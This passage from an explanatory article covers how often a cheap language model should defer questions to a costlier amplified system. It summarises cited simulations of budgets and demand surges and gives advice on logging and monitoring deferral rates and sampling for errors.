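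Mahmood finds that cascades are rarely the provider's best choice, but this depends on the strong assumption that each attempt at a task has the same chance of success. Under that assumption, a failure reveals nothing about how hard the task is. Bouchard's cascades did well because low confidence scores do help identify hard tasks. The assumption also makes asking again look more useful than it is, since language models often repeat the same mistake. Mahmood's paper contains no usage data, and the users in its model know the provider's policy in advance, which real users do not.

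Mahmood's model is also too optimistic about IDA because it assumes that users can tell when an answer has failed. On the questions IDA is meant for, users often could not tell, so they would accept a wrong answer and stay subscribed. The provider would then lose little by deferring less, at least until the mistakes had visible consequences.

### What a surge in demand does to the rate

*How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (Rath, 2026) simulates an online shop in which a simple rule handles most products and a language model, at 20 times the cost, handles the rest. A product goes to the model only if both its estimated difficulty and its estimated value are high enough. The data are all synthetic, and Rath ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the figures illustrate how such a system can behave but don't predict how it would perform in a real shop.

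Having the router consider value as well as difficulty helped a little. About 60 per cent of the truly valuable products went to the model either way, but valuable products made up 98.3 per cent of what the model handled, up from 94.3 per cent with difficulty alone.

In a 30-day simulation, 13.5 per cent of products went to the model on normal days. On three peak days, volume rose 2.5-fold, the mix shifted towards expensive goods, and the share sent to the model rose to 23.5 per cent. Expensive calls to the model therefore increased from about 27 to 117 a day. The router worked as before. In Rath's main test, it sent the model every premium and luxury product, about 5 per cent of mid-priced products and none of the cheaper ones. Applying those rates to the peak-day mix gives 24 per cent, so the new mix explains the whole rise in the share.

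Rath then imposed a fixed daily budget based on normal days, which paid for only 27 calls a day. On peak days the share of products sent to the model fell to 5.4 per cent, and the share of valuable products that reached it fell from 70.1 to 16.2 per cent. The efficiency score, which is the value of the products sent to the model divided by the total cost, rose from 11.0 to 18.9. This was the best score of the four simulated policies, so a manager who looked only at efficiency would have thought the budget was a success.

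The budget reduced the number of products covered more than their total value, because it went to the most valuable products first. The products still covered were worth 64 per cent as much as those covered without the budget, calculated by multiplying each product's efficiency score by its cost. A student would limit its losses in the same way if it ranked questions by stakes rather than only by its own uncertainty.

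Rath's alternative sets each day's budget at 8 per cent of the estimated value of that day's products. On peak days this budget never ran out and coverage remained at 70.1 per cent, but the daily bill was about four times that of a normal day. A shop can pay for that out of its extra sales, but a service with flat subscriptions might not be able to. A team of human reviewers would soon have a long queue.

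### What to log and how to read it

A developer needs the deferral rate for each type of question, because an overall rate can hide large differences. In Rath's main test, the overall rate was 11.8 per cent, but the rates for different types of question were zero, 5 and 100 per cent. The developer also needs to measure the gate's quality for each type. Rath's difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with true difficulty across all products but almost none within any category, so they could be used to identify the hard categories but not the hard products within them.

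The rate should also count tasks instead of messages. Suppose a student handles 90 tasks in one message each and defers another 10, after the user has asked five times for each. It has deferred 10 per cent of tasks but only 10 of 140 messages, or 7 per cent. The second figure falls, and so looks better, when users have to repeat themselves more often.

For each consultation, the log should record the full cost and whether the answer differed from the student's. At $1 per consultation, each correction costs at least $2.50 if 40 per cent of consultations change the answer, and at least $10 if 10 per cent do, which may be more than the correction is worth.

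None of this detects the student's mistakes on questions it answers itself. To find them, the developer has to send a random sample of those questions to the amplified system. If the two answers differ on 30 of 1,000 sampled questions, the true share of differing answers is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. At $1 per question, a weekly sample costs $1,000, which is small for a service that gets a million questions a day, and the amplified system's answers can also be used as training data. The sample should include enough questions of each important type, since 1,000 random questions may contain hardly any on a topic such as dangerous combinations of medicines.

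The table lists some patterns a developer might see and their most likely explanations.

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral falls, and the sample of kept questions shows no more differences than before | The student has learned from the amplified system | Accept the lower rate |
| Deferral falls, but the sample shows more differences | The student has become overconfident, or someone has tightened the budget | Recalibrate the student or restore the old threshold |
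| Deferral rises overall but not within any type | Users are asking more questions of the types the student often defers | Plan for a higher rate |
| Deferral rises within one type | The questions are getting harder, or the new student is worse at them | Collect more training answers of that type |
| Consultations cost more | The trees are larger, or more sub-questions lead to further consultations | Recalculate the affordable deferral rate |
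| Fewer consultations change the answer | The student defers needlessly, or the amplified system repeats its mistakes | Check some of the answers against an independent source |

The second pattern can appear whenever a new student replaces an old one. Evans and colleagues cite research that found image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default, though adjusting a single parameter largely corrected this. A threshold that suited the old student may therefore be wrong for the new one, so the developer should set it again after every round of distillation.

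Lowering the deferral rate is the quickest way to meet a budget, but also the most dangerous. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day at 1 cent each and defers 1 per cent of them to $1 consultations. Its daily bill is $20,000. Halving the deferral rate reduces the bill to $15,000. But if 30 per cent of the dropped consultations would have corrected a mistake, users now receive 1,500 more wrong answers a day. The service saves $3.33 per additional mistake, which is enough to justify the change for film recommendations but far too little for medical advice.

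Lowering the deferral rate cuts the next bill, but the resulting mistakes may never be noticed, especially if harmful answers look satisfactory to the people who receive them. A developer who has to cut costs should first try cheaper consultations and a better gate. If that is not enough, they should lower the rate only for types of question where little is at stake and the sample shows few differences, and charge more for the rest.
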